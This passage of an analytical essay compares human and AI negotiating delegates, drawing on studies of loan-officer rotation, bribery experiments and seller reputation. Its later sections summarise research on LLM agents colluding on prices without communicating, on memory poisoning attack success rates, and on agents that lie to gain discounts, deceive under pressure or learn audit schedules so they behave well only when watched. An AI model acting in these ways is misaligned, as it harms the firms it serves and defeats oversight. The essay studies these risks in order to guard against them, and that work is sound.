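| Sick leave | 32 | −1.19 | +2.15 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | +0.21 | +0.76 |
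| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | −1.13 | +0.92 |
| Resignation | 15 | −0.67 | −0.30 | +1.16 |

Officers on sick leave had serious, unexpected illnesses and no chance to brief anyone. Their clients were the only group that clearly borrowed more from other banks, which suggests that many were still good customers. Officers who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice. Most had offers from other banks, and they had reason to hand over their clients properly because people in this small job market know one another.

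The averages only weakly support Drexler and Schoar's conclusion that a handover by a willing officer prevents most of the damage. New loans fell more than half as much after a resignation as during sick leave, and with only 15 resignations, the difference is well within the margin of error. Missed payments rose at least as much after resignations as during sick leave.

Differences between clients also support this conclusion. When loan officers were on sick leave, the chance of a new loan fell by 2.56 points for clients with small loans and low credit scores, who are hard to judge from records. It fell by only 1.18 points for otherwise similar clients with larger loans. Drexler and Schoar found no such difference after resignations, as one would expect if the departing officers had passed on information missing from the records.

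A sick leave had the same effect however long the relationship had lasted. If loyalty grew steadily over the years, long-standing clients should have reacted more strongly than new ones.

Officers going on maternity leave had months to prepare, and some used the time to make loans early. Their clients applied more often in the month before the leave and borrowed less from other banks. A firm that plans to replace its delegate could likewise close its open deals first. Even with the officers' preparation, the default rate among clients already more than 60 days late rose by 8.5 points during maternity leave.

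A randomised experiment suggests that regular personal contact can be enough for clients, even when the person contacting them changes. In *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India*, Schoar studied small-business borrowers at India's largest commercial bank. Some received regular calls from one assigned manager. For others, the bank randomly picked a member of a small team to make each call. Both groups repaid much better than other borrowers and were more satisfied with the bank.

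### What a change of negotiator can prevent

Dismissals of loan officers at BancoEstado caused the largest fall in new loans, but the bank may have been better off without some of those loans. Approval rates fell most for clients who had been with the dismissed officer for a long time. Drexler and Schoar suspect that weak officers had kept renewing loans to failing clients to hide their own earlier mistakes, which a new officer had no reason to do.

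Some banks rotate their officers regularly for this reason. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy recommended that an officer handle a company for no more than three years. Officers rated each company's credit risk every month on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. An officer who had managed a company for years had a reason to hide bad news about it, because the news reflected on the officer's own work.

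The researchers checked the ratings against later defaults, allowing for other banks' ratings of the same companies. At the end of an officer's second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1. At the end of the third year, when a successor might soon take over, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Officers became more honest even about companies they ended up keeping, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change their ratings. Computer-calculated ratings based on verifiable data showed no such pattern.

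The reason is how reporting bad news affected the officers' careers. Those who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies, but the penalty was two to four times larger if a successor exposed the problem. Successors faced no penalty for reporting bad news in their first six months. A firm with a long-serving delegate therefore has reason to doubt the delegate's account of its own deals until somebody else has checked it.

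Rotation works less well when nobody can verify what the outgoing officer knew. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that if a loan fails after a change of officer, the bank may be unable to tell which officer was at fault, so each has less reason to work hard on the loan. They conclude that rotation improves discipline when a bank has hard, checkable information and can hurt performance when it relies on soft information.

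A change of negotiator can also break up a corrupt relationship. Abbink (1999) tested this in *Staff Rotation* with students who played firms and public officials for 30 rounds. In each round, the official could choose an honest option, which gave the firm and the official 36 points each, or a harmful one. The harmful option gave the firm 56 points and the official 30, and took 3 points from each of 16 other participants.

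The firm could first pay a fee of 2 points to offer the official a bribe of up to 9, and the experimenter tripled any bribe that the official accepted. If the official took a bribe of 6 and chose the harmful option, the firm and the official each ended with 48 points, 12 more than if they had been honest, while the other participants lost 48 in total. The official could also keep the bribe without choosing the harmful option. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both the firm and the official would lose all their earnings.

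When the same pairs stayed together, the average bribe was 2.93 points and officials chose the harmful option in 43.3% of rounds. When partners changed at random, the figures were 1.65 points and 14.3%. The random changes removed the ability to recognise a partner but not repeated contact, because each firm in Abbink's second group kept meeting the same three officials without either side knowing it.

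Later experiments broadly agree, though they differ on whose behaviour changes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries did favours in return for bribes less often when they faced strangers. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), officials had committed themselves to returning the favour if bribed. Rotation reduced how often they accepted bribes but didn't change how many firms offered one.

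Rotation could disrupt honest favours in the same way, such as the supplier's priority delivery in return for the firm's early payment, unless the firm keeps a record of them for the next delegate. The firm can record the early payment because it was the firm's own favour, whereas a buyer who takes a bribe will keep it out of the records. Replacing the negotiator while keeping the firm's records therefore preserves the favours the firm knows about and makes secret ones harder to repay. Abbink's experiment leaves out the cost of training replacements, which may be large for people and small for copies of a program.

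### A reputation that belongs to an account

Buyers who have never dealt with a seller may still pay more because of its public record. It is hard to tell how much more from ordinary sales data, because sellers with good ratings may also write better descriptions or offer better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names.

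The dealer, who was also one of the researchers, sold old postcards on eBay. His usual account had a net score of more than 2,000, with only one negative rating. He prepared matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under that account and which to sell under one of seven new accounts. He gave buyers the same service under every account.

Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established account, which sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new accounts. The premium is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about -1% to almost 20%. The same person was behind every sale, so any premium was due to the account. A firm that replaces its delegate should therefore keep the old account, because counterparts would not recognize a new name.

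In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings, and this had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. That test used only 35 pairs, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

A public record may also be a poor substitute for direct experience. Resnick and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which buyers decided whether to send money and sellers decided whether to ship. Information about strangers' past conduct increased trust and honesty, but not to the level participants reached in repeated play. The pump-seal supplier has ten years of its own experience with the firm, so a public score would matter more to a supplier the firm is approaching for the first time.

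### Replacing a program instead of a person

When a loan officer falls ill, the bank loses access to what the officer knows, and an officer who resigns passes on only as much as time and goodwill allow. If the negotiator is a program, the firm can copy its notes exactly, even after shutting it down without warning. Little should be lost if the same model then reads those notes, but a different model may interpret them differently. Neither can recover what the first program never wrote down.

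Perfect copying could also make the other side more guarded. Drexler and Schoar cite evidence from interviews with loan officers in Chicago that borrowers disclosed private information only within close relationships. A sales manager who would tell a trusted buyer about a cash shortage may not tell a program whose notes anyone at the buyer's firm can read.

The benefits of rotation may not fully carry over to programs either. The officers in Argentina became more honest because a successor could gain by exposing them. A program has no career to protect, although one that writes its own notes might learn to leave out failures if the firm judges it by those notes. A new copy of the same model may share its predecessor's blind spots, so a person or a different model would probably be better at checking the predecessor's work.

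None of these field studies used a program as the negotiator, so they can't show whether a supplier would feel any loyalty to one. People did exchange favours with programs in the Human-Agent League, but only over a few sessions. A new delegate can benefit from a supplier's goodwill if it is towards the firm, but if it was towards a human buyer, the firm may lose it when it first hands the job to a program. Later resets would then have little goodwill left to destroy, and a careful handover would help the firm most at that first change, while the buyer is still there to introduce the new arrangement and explain what the files leave out.

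## Risks that persistent memory adds

The notes that help a delegate in its next session can also harm the firm it works for. Some harm comes from the notes themselves, for example when one contains a false price. Other harm arises only if the delegate's goal includes the results of later sessions. One test is whether the problem would remain if the delegate kept its notes but its goal covered only today's deal. If it would not, the longer horizon is the cause, and deleting the notes may not solve the problem.

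### Giving up money today for an easier deal later

Suppose a vendor rents one delegate to many firms and scores it on its total savings for all of them. This quarter the delegate could push the seal supplier's price from 90 down to 86, which would save the pump firm 4,000. But next month it has to buy gaskets from the same supplier for another client, and the supplier would make up for the hard bargain by charging that client 6,000 more. The delegate would therefore score 2,000 higher by settling at 90, but the pump firm would pay 4,000 more so that the other client could avoid the increase.

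Let $w$ be the weight that the delegate's goal gives to later sessions. Settling at 90 instead of 86 changes its score by

$$-4{,}000 + 6{,}000\,w,$$

which is positive only if $w$ is above two-thirds. For a delegate whose goal covers one session, $w$ is 0, so the concession costs it 4,000 whatever its notes contain. Ten years of notes might give it a better estimate of the 6,000, but it would still multiply that figure by zero. Memory alone doesn't create a reason to trade one deal against another, though it makes such trades easier to carry out once the goal rewards them.

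A long horizon can serve the firm. If all the later sessions belong to the same firm, it may want its delegate to accept a loss now, for example by refusing a surcharge to deter later ones. The risk arises when the delegate's future score and the firm's future interests differ. A delegate that will lose its job after one more failed session might overpay to get a deal, even if the firm would rather walk away.

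The obvious remedy is to reward each session separately. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that this doesn't always work. They had a simple program play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
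| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the reward on the next move by 1. The researchers trained the program to maximize only its current reward, so it should have defected every time. Cooperation was a sign that it was also maximizing later rewards.

Ordinary training produced programs that defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, this often produced programs that cooperated. A program that had cooperated on the previous move earned more on the move the researchers measured, so its copies spread. None of these programs could see its own previous move, so they didn't need memory to behave as if they cared about the future.

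A vendor could do the same thing by accident. If it runs 20 delegates and each year replaces the four least profitable with copies of the four most profitable, it favours delegates that built goodwill with their suppliers, even if each delegate's stated goal covers only one session.

This can also happen without copying the winners. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It seldom changed its move, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher, and it attributed the higher rewards to its current move.

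Their remedy was to keep moving the programs between copies of the game, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier choices. This brought cooperation down to nearly the normal level in most of these tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated news service, where copying the best programs had led to faster changes in readers' interests. A vendor could rotate its delegates among suppliers in the same way. The programs were tiny, each with a single adjustable number, so the results show that selection can lengthen a program's horizon, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial negotiators.

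### Delegates that stop competing

Two delegates that both get credit for closing deals might settle at 96 every quarter without haggling, even if 88 was possible. This resembles the bribery in Abbink's experiment, where fixed pairs of firms and officials did more harm to outsiders than changing pairs, but the delegates don't have to pay each other.

Researchers have mostly studied a related problem, in which rival sellers keep prices high. It affects the pump firm if two seal makers both use delegates and compete for its order every quarter.

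In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had competing Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, which is where prices would settle if each seller chose its best price for a single period. They responded to a price cut by lowering prices for several periods, then gradually raising them again. But the programs needed long training and competitors could easily exploit them, so economists doubted that firms would use them.

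Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival sellers over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits. It also read the plans and insights it had written to two separate files in the previous period. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the rival was a program. The agents could not talk to each other.

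Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged 1.92. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.69. When the instructions only repeated the aim of long-run profit, prices were higher and sometimes passed 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. In February 2026, they reran the second version with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of 1.79.

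The agents' written notes had some effect on these prices. The researchers returned to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered the price by about as much.

That doesn't show how much of the high price depended on notes. Fish and colleagues emptied the insights file each time they replaced the plans, and they never ran the two-seller market without notes. They tested agents without notes only for a seller with no competitor, where 6 of 12 found the most profitable price, compared with all 12 agents with notes.

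### The same memory with different goals

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of market, but kept memory constant and varied how much the agents were told to value future rounds. The agents were based on DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download, and each saw up to 100 past rounds and its own previous plan. Their instructions set a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones.

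| Pair of agents | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Both patient, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |

Each row is based on ten runs. The two short-sighted agents had the same records as the two patient ones and still priced competitively, so memory alone wasn't enough to keep prices high. Memory mattered too, since in the last row prices fell by more than half of the original 22% when one of two patient agents could no longer see what its rival had charged.

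This fits the condition for honesty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to which Keppo and colleagues add $\rho$, the probability that the other side notices a breach. In the earlier notation, cooperation lasts if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+\rho(R-P)}.$$

With the earlier payoffs ($T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$), the threshold is 0.5 when the other side always notices, 0.67 when it notices half the time, and 1 when it never does. To collude, sellers therefore need both some record of each other's behaviour and a reason to care about later rounds. A customer can make collusion harder by removing either. The pump firm can't control how much the seal makers care about later rounds, but it can stop telling each of them what the other bid.

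Written instructions may not reliably shorten an agent's time horizon. Fish and colleagues told their agents that it was always better to receive profit sooner than later. With that instruction, prices averaged 1.685, compared with 1.689 without it, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Fish and colleagues gave only a general preference, whereas Keppo and colleagues gave a number and, in the extreme case, told agents to ignore the future altogether. The two studies also used different models. A firm that limits its delegate to one session should check that doing so changes the delegate's behaviour.

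The form of the memory also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two kinds of agent in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. One kind read a full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. The other read a summary of its own results and updated its pricing every 25 or 50 periods. Both kept written notes. Two agents of the first kind kept prices well above cost when they competed with each other, while prices between two of the second kind fell close to the lowest available level.

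In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices more than any other single change. At least 96% of the agents' written explanations discussed the rival when they could read the full record, compared with at most 6% when they had a summary and no rival prices. Bichler and colleagues ran each variation only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

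Their results also show that sellers don't always need to watch each other to keep prices high. Two copies of UCB, a standard learning program, kept prices near the maximum although each learned only from its own profits. High prices can therefore come from the way a program learns, and a firm can't rule them out just by hiding the rival's bids.

### How easily high prices break down

Competitors can break up this kind of pricing without regulators' help. Bichler and colleagues pitted a language-model agent against a learning program that kept its price just below the agent's. The program took 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods, and the agent abandoned its high price after about 200. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, but only 11% above with four and 3% with five.

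Infrequent deals also limit the risk. Keppo and colleagues' patient pairs took an average of 195 rounds to settle on a price, which would be almost 49 years of quarterly deals. Delegates that negotiate thousands of small contracts or change prices daily could settle much sooner.

All of these agents could communicate only through prices, while negotiators also exchange messages. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Bidders can also collude against whoever runs an auction. When Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, one set of instructions led them to bid well below its value. Each earned an average profit of about 11.5% of that value, compared with 0.6% under instructions that stressed winning.

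Some studies examine settings closer to a firm's dealings with its suppliers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso (2026) in which shopping platforms and sellers, without any agreement, learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided markets without communicating directly. But none of these studies measured whether a buyer's delegate and a supplier's delegate bargain less hard with each other after many sessions.

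The numbers above come from simulated markets. According to Keppo and colleagues, companies began using language models for pricing too recently to have produced much public data. They cite field research by Assad and colleagues (2024) on German petrol stations, where margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. That research covers real prices, but not agents that negotiate or keep written notes.

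### False entries in the notes

Suppose the delegate's notes wrongly record that the firm agreed to pay for freight, at 2 per seal. The delegate then pays it every quarter, which costs the firm 8,000 a year until someone checks. A delegate with a one-session goal would make the same mistake, so this risk comes from memory itself. A reset delegate might also believe a false claim about freight, but it would not carry the claim into the next session.

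In *memory poisoning*, someone plants false or harmful content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later behaviour. In tests reported in *MemPoison* (2026), planted content shifted the answers of ten agents with no special defences towards the attacker's target in 55 to 67% of cases. The same agents got 91 to 97% of tasks right when their memory was clean, so high accuracy on ordinary tasks did not show that an agent could resist poisoning. Content from another agent or a software tool did more damage than content from the user. A delegate gets most of what it knows about a supplier from the supplier's messages and documents, so it would be exposed in a similar way.

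Other studies report higher rates, but often under easier conditions for the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that claimed to get false content into memory more than 95% of the time and to change the agent's behaviour more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but notes that those tests largely used idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that many attacks assume direct access to the stored memory or to the user's account, which a supplier wouldn't normally have. Another attack worked only if the agent saved the same content hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would stop it.

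A regular supplier has an advantage that these tests don't measure, because it gets another chance every quarter. Suppose each session carries a 5% chance that a false claim by the supplier enters the notes as fact. If the sessions are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n,$$

or about 19% after a year and 87% after ten years. A real supplier would also risk losing the account if the firm found out, and the firm can check many claims against its invoices. Those checks are less useful for a claim about the future, such as an expected shortage, or about something the two sides discussed but never signed.

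Defences help but leave a substantial risk. In *MemPoison*, cleaning the stored content reduced the attack success rate to 27% overall, ranging from 8% at the lowest difficulty level to 37% at the highest. The agents still got about 93% of ordinary tasks right, so the cleaning did little to impair their normal work. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that warnings in an agent's instructions reduced poisoning for some models but not reliably for others, and that attackers who knew the wording could adapt to it.

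Detectors that read a model's internal activity did better at separating poisoned documents from clean ones. They scored above 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and needed as few as 125 training documents. A firm that rents its delegate from a vendor may not have access to that internal activity, but the vendor could run the detector itself.

Reducing the risk further may mean losing some of memory's benefits. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents do better on long tasks when they save and look up information freely, but that these habits also give attackers more opportunities. For the pump firm, the safest notes would contain only prices and dates copied from signed contracts, but they would leave out the supplier's explanation for last year's price rise, which the next session might depend on. The rates above come from benchmark tests, not from delegates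 negotiating real contracts.

### One client's limit in another client's deal

A vendor's delegate may work for two clients that want the same goods. Suppose that after the flood at the supplier's plant, the pump firm and a rival together need more seals than the supplier can deliver. The delegate has negotiated for the pump firm before, and its memory records that the firm will never pay more than 105. Working for the rival, the delegate offers 106 and gets the stock. A filter that searches its messages for confidential figures would find nothing, because the delegate hasn't disclosed the pump firm's limit to anyone.

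The delegate could also reveal the limit outright. If the supplier learned that the firm would pay up to 105, it could hold out for 104 instead of the usual 88, which would cost the firm an extra 16,000 in one quarter. Memory causes the harm in both cases, because even a delegate that cares only about today's client benefits from knowing the other client's limit.

Episodic memory is an agent's memory of particular events it took part in, as opposed to general facts. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) warns that an agent might remember things its user would prefer it to forget and share them with others. Companies could also use the agents they sell or rent to collect commercially valuable information about their users. DeChant argues that these things could happen but does not measure how often agents leak such information.

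If each client had a separate store that the delegate couldn't open while working for anyone else, the pump firm's limit would stay out of the rival's negotiation. DeChant recommends that users be able to delete individual memories and detach them from the rest of the system, which is much easier if the memories are in separate files. An agent's own history is also easier to withhold from it than public information, because the agent can't look up that history on the internet.

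Separate files aren't enough if the vendor also trains its model on clients' negotiations. Training could store the limit in the model itself, where even a reset delegate might draw on it. DeChant notes that methods for removing information from a trained model aren't yet reliable. Fish and colleagues excluded their agents' messages from future training so that the agents couldn't influence one another through it.

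Leaks between competitors can also make collusion easier. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were highest when both patient sellers could see each other's past prices. They connect this result to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, over information sharing among competitors. If two seal makers hire the same vendor and its delegate remembers both clients' bids, they share that information even if they never communicate directly.

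### Testing a delegate that keeps changing

Before using a delegate, a firm might run it through 100 practice negotiations and approve it if it pays reasonable prices. A year later, the same model has a file of past deals, which may have changed its behaviour even though nobody has updated the software. The practice results may no longer apply, because the firm tested the delegate with an empty file.

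In Fish and colleagues' experiment, replacing one sentence in the notes was enough to move prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents with similar underlying models priced very differently depending on how they received their history, and concluded that an auditor has to look beyond the model and its instructions. In the negotiation league, the program AgentFO2 got worse over hundreds of rounds with the same opponents, a decline that a short test would have missed.

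DeChant argues that nobody can know an agent's future memories before it starts work, because they depend on what other people and agents do. The agent may also draw the wrong lesson from an event. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour, then walks into the neighbour's flat to get sugar because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission. A delegate could make a similar mistake if its notes recorded that the firm once paid late without penalty but not that the supplier had agreed to the delay.

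A large collection of memories might also weaken a model's safety training. DeChant cites research in which several hundred examples in a model's instructions could override its safeguards, and suggests that recalled events could have the same effect. This could happen even if nobody planted the memories deliberately. For example, if the delegate exaggerated a rival's quote and got a discount in forty sessions, its memories of those sessions might act as examples of how to negotiate.

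Memory could also help an agent behave well only when someone is watching. DeChant suggests that an agent with memory could learn when safety audits take place or what they cover. If the firm reviews its deals in the last week of each quarter, a delegate with dated notes could notice the pattern, while a reset delegate would have to work it out again. Whether a delegate has a motive to exploit the pattern depends on its goal, since one whose goal covers only one session has little reason to avoid a penalty that comes later.

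The evidence that memory makes agents more deceptive is thin. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. It deceived people about three times as often when it could write down its reasoning. DeChant calls this a crude form of memory, but it held thoughts about the current task rather than notes from earlier ones, so the increase may have come more from planning than from remembering.

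A firm can copy the delegate together with its notes, which it can't do with a human buyer, and test the copy without disturbing the real negotiations. Fish and colleagues used a similar method when they returned to a chosen period, changed the notes and compared the next prices. The firm could give the same practice negotiations to a copy with no notes and to one with a year of notes. If the copy with no notes settled at 90 on average and the other at 94, the firm would know that something in the notes was costing it money.

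Such a test has to look real, because a delegate might notice that the practice supplier doesn't match the one in its records. Asking the delegate about its behaviour can't replace the test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion with other sellers, it answered no, although the agents in their experiment used a model from the same family and kept prices high. None of these studies tested a negotiating agent that had built up notes over a year of real work.

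### Using the notes for oversight

DeChant also sees safety benefits in an agent's memory. People can't watch everything a busy agent does, so they need a record to find out what happened and begin explaining why. If the pump firm's costs suddenly rise, the firm could search its delegate's history for the first session in which the delegate accepted a surcharge. Without that history, the firm would have only the contracts and whatever messages somebody saved.

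The firm could also use the record to change later behaviour. DeChant suggests deleting episodes that an agent shouldn't imitate, or adding examples of good and bad conduct that it never experienced. If a delegate invented a rival quote, the firm could mark the episode as conduct to avoid instead of deleting it, since the next delegate still needs to know about the lie.

However, a readable file doesn't reveal everything. Bichler and colleagues treat their agents' written plans as evidence of behaviour rather than a direct view of how the model reached its decisions. They cite research in which pricing agents reached collusive results though their written reasoning showed no sign of collusion. An auditor should therefore check the notes against prices and outcomes, even when the notes seem harmless.

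DeChant proposes that people should be able to understand an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, but that the agent should not be able to edit them. Otherwise, an agent whose reward depends on its own record of its performance could raise the reward by changing the record. The loan officers in Argentina faced a similar temptation when they rated companies they had managed for years.

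A persistent delegate breaks that last rule by definition, and many current designs break it too. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, whatever an agent wrote replaced the previous contents of its files, and the buying agent in *E-Commerce Bench* could revise and delete its notes. If the firm saves a dated copy before every change, it can at least trace when the freight charge first appeared and which session it came from.

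## Fresh delegates with records kept by the principal

Dated copies let a firm trace a bad note after it has done harm. If the firm instead starts a fresh delegate each quarter with a record kept by the principal, no delegate edits the history it works from. How much the firm loses by doing this depends on whether the lessons of past deals can be separated from the negotiator who made them.

### Drexler's case for learning without a lasting agent

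The general argument comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology engineer (not the co-author of the Chilean bank study). Drexler points out that people call a child intelligent for what it can learn and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. The two abilities normally go together in humans, but an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate the two by training a model, freezing it and releasing a version that does its job without learning from it.

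Improvement then happens outside the individual delegate. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, the maker collects data from all the cars, trains a new version, tests it and sends it out, while the individual cars don't learn. A fleet of $N$ cars gathers a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car falls by the same factor. Drexler describes such systems as services that perform bounded tasks for a client.

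He also thinks this makes AI safer. A system can't pass on information it never received, and a task with a fixed end gives it no reason to gather resources for later. He suggests preventing collusion between systems by giving each problem to a copy with no memory of earlier problems.

Pooled learning could provide general bargaining skill. A vendor with 500 clients that each hold four sessions a year could learn from 2,000 sessions annually, which would take a delegate with one supplier 500 years. Thompson's experiments suggest that some of this practice would transfer to new opponents. But the pump firm's delegate wouldn't learn from pooling that its supplier accepted 88 last spring, unless the vendor stored the firm's dealings where other clients' delegates might use them. The comparison with driving is also limited, because a supplier remembers what the last delegate did and may hold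 a grudge.

Drexler's later writing keeps the central claim but gives memory a larger role. In an update four years after the report, Drexler called persistent memory "strictly optional". He also conceded that language models might have made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) accepts that complex work will benefit from lasting knowledge and accumulated skills, and denies only that these require a lasting "self". *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, also by Drexler, adds that learning can be collective, auditable and filtered. A file that the firm checks before giving it to a new delegate would fit that description.

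Some critics doubt that buyers will choose services over agents. An owner who only wants money can use an agent that earns it with almost no supervision. A busy purchasing office might likewise prefer a single delegate, told to keep seal costs down for ten years, over a design that needs files, rules and reviewers.

### The case for a negotiator who stays

Negotiation is harder to divide into separate tasks than driving, because a negotiator often makes promises about their own future behaviour. Suppose a buyer who has handled the account for ten years asks the supplier to accept a loss now and promises to make up for it in autumn. The supplier can judge that promise by the buyer's past conduct, and knows the buyer will have to face them again in autumn. A delegate the firm will delete on Friday can't offer either assurance. Its successor will follow a file and instructions that the supplier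 never sees. If the firm leaves the promise out of the file, the successor won't know about it and will deny it without lying.

A long-serving negotiator also knows things that nobody has written down. This is one likely reason BancoEstado's lending fell when loan officers were away, even though the bank kept its files. A good buyer may know which of the sales manager's refusals are final without being able to explain how. The sales manager may also be loyal to that buyer rather than to the buyer's firm, in which case each replacement would have to earn that loyalty again.

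The argument from unwritten knowledge is weaker for a language-model delegate, which learns about the supplier from messages and documents. If the model is frozen, the session doesn't change it, so a full transcript contains what the delegate learned. A loan officer's files, by contrast, don't contain what the officer saw on visits. The firm loses the delegate's knowledge only when it shortens the transcript.

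The argument from commitment is stronger, but keeping the same delegate doesn't bind the firm to its promises, because the firm can edit or replace that delegate too. The supplier needs a way to hold the firm to a promise, such as the supplier's own copy of it.

The evidence on goodwill is mixed. Schoar's Indian borrowers responded well even when the caller changed, but the callers were people. Natangelo (2025) proposes a test of whether a language model remains the same interlocutor over time, with five parts: memory of the situation, lasting goals, self-correction, stable style and meaning, and a stable role. A firm could provide several of these from outside the model by using the same model each quarter with the same instructions and a good file. The test is a conceptual framework, so it can't show whether a sales manager would feel loyal to a model set up this way.

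### Three quarters of pump seals

Suppose the firm tries each design from spring to autumn. All three delegates use the same model, and their goal covers only the current session. In spring they have no history to draw on. Each settles at 88 per seal, and the supplier promises the firm its full 1,000 seals in any shortage.

In summer the supplier falsely claims that the firm agreed in spring to pay freight of 2 per seal. The spring contract doesn't mention freight, and all three delegates believe the claim. The supplier doesn't repeat it in autumn. The last two rows of the table give the cost above 88 per seal with no freight, assuming, as before, that a delegate with no price history settles at 96.

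| | Reset delegate | Persistent delegate | Fresh delegate with the firm's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows at the summer opening offer | The quote of 110 and the firm's limit of 105 | Also the spring price and the shortage promise, from its own notes | Also the spring price and the shortage promise, from the firm's file |
| What the supplier can expect | The same approach each quarter, with no memory of favours or breaches | A memory of favours and breaches, and behaviour that may change as the notes grow | A memory of whatever favours and breaches the firm recorded |
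| The freight claim by autumn | Forgotten, but it may work again | A fact in the notes | An unconfirmed claim in the file |
| Extra cost in summer | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Extra cost in autumn | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Most of the reset delegate's extra cost comes from settling at 96. If it got the price down to 90 each time, its total would fall from 18,000 to 6,000. The zero in the last column assumes that the fresh delegate refuses to pay when an entry is unconfirmed, or that someone at the firm checks the spring messages. If somebody copies the claim into the file without its source, the fresh delegate will pay just as the persistent one does.

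Rising costs could reverse the ranking. If the supplier's floor rose to 92, the two delegates that know the spring price might insist on 88 and leave the firm paying the other maker 105. The reset delegate could still settle at 96, which would save the firm 9,000.

None of the three would refuse a surcharge to deter later ones if its goal covers only one session. The firm has to make refusal a standing rule, which it can give even to a reset delegate. With a record, the delegate also knows that this supplier has tried surcharges before.

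### What the record contains and who writes it

A short record for the seal supplier might look like this:

| Entry | Source | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seals at 88, with the rubber price on that date | Signed contract | After a year, or when rubber moves by 5% |
| Supplier promised the full 1,000 in a shortage | Supplier's message, which a buyer at the firm confirmed | When the promise ends by its own terms |
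| Firm paid 20 days early | Bank statement | When the supplier has returned the favour |
| Supplier tried to add a surcharge of 3, and the firm walked away | Session transcript | After four sessions without another attempt |
| Supplier claims the firm pays freight | Supplier's message, unconfirmed | Before the next session, unless someone confirms it |

The record should include the promises the supplier kept as well as those it broke, because after ten years a list of breaches alone would make almost any supplier look dishonest. The firm could also tell the delegate about past breaches but not about the prices the supplier accepted. In the pricing models, a record of breaches supported honesty, while a record of accepted prices could make the other side hide its limit. The supplier would become more open, though, only if it believed that the delegate had not seen those prices.

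Drexler argues against combining planning, decisions, task performance, reporting and auditing in one opaque process. In the seal purchase, the delegate would negotiate but not write to the record. Software would copy prices from signed contracts, the accounts department would enter payments, and the maintenance department would enter failed seals. The delegate could propose other entries for someone else to check. Nobody would overwrite an old entry, and each correction would be a new entry with its own date and source.

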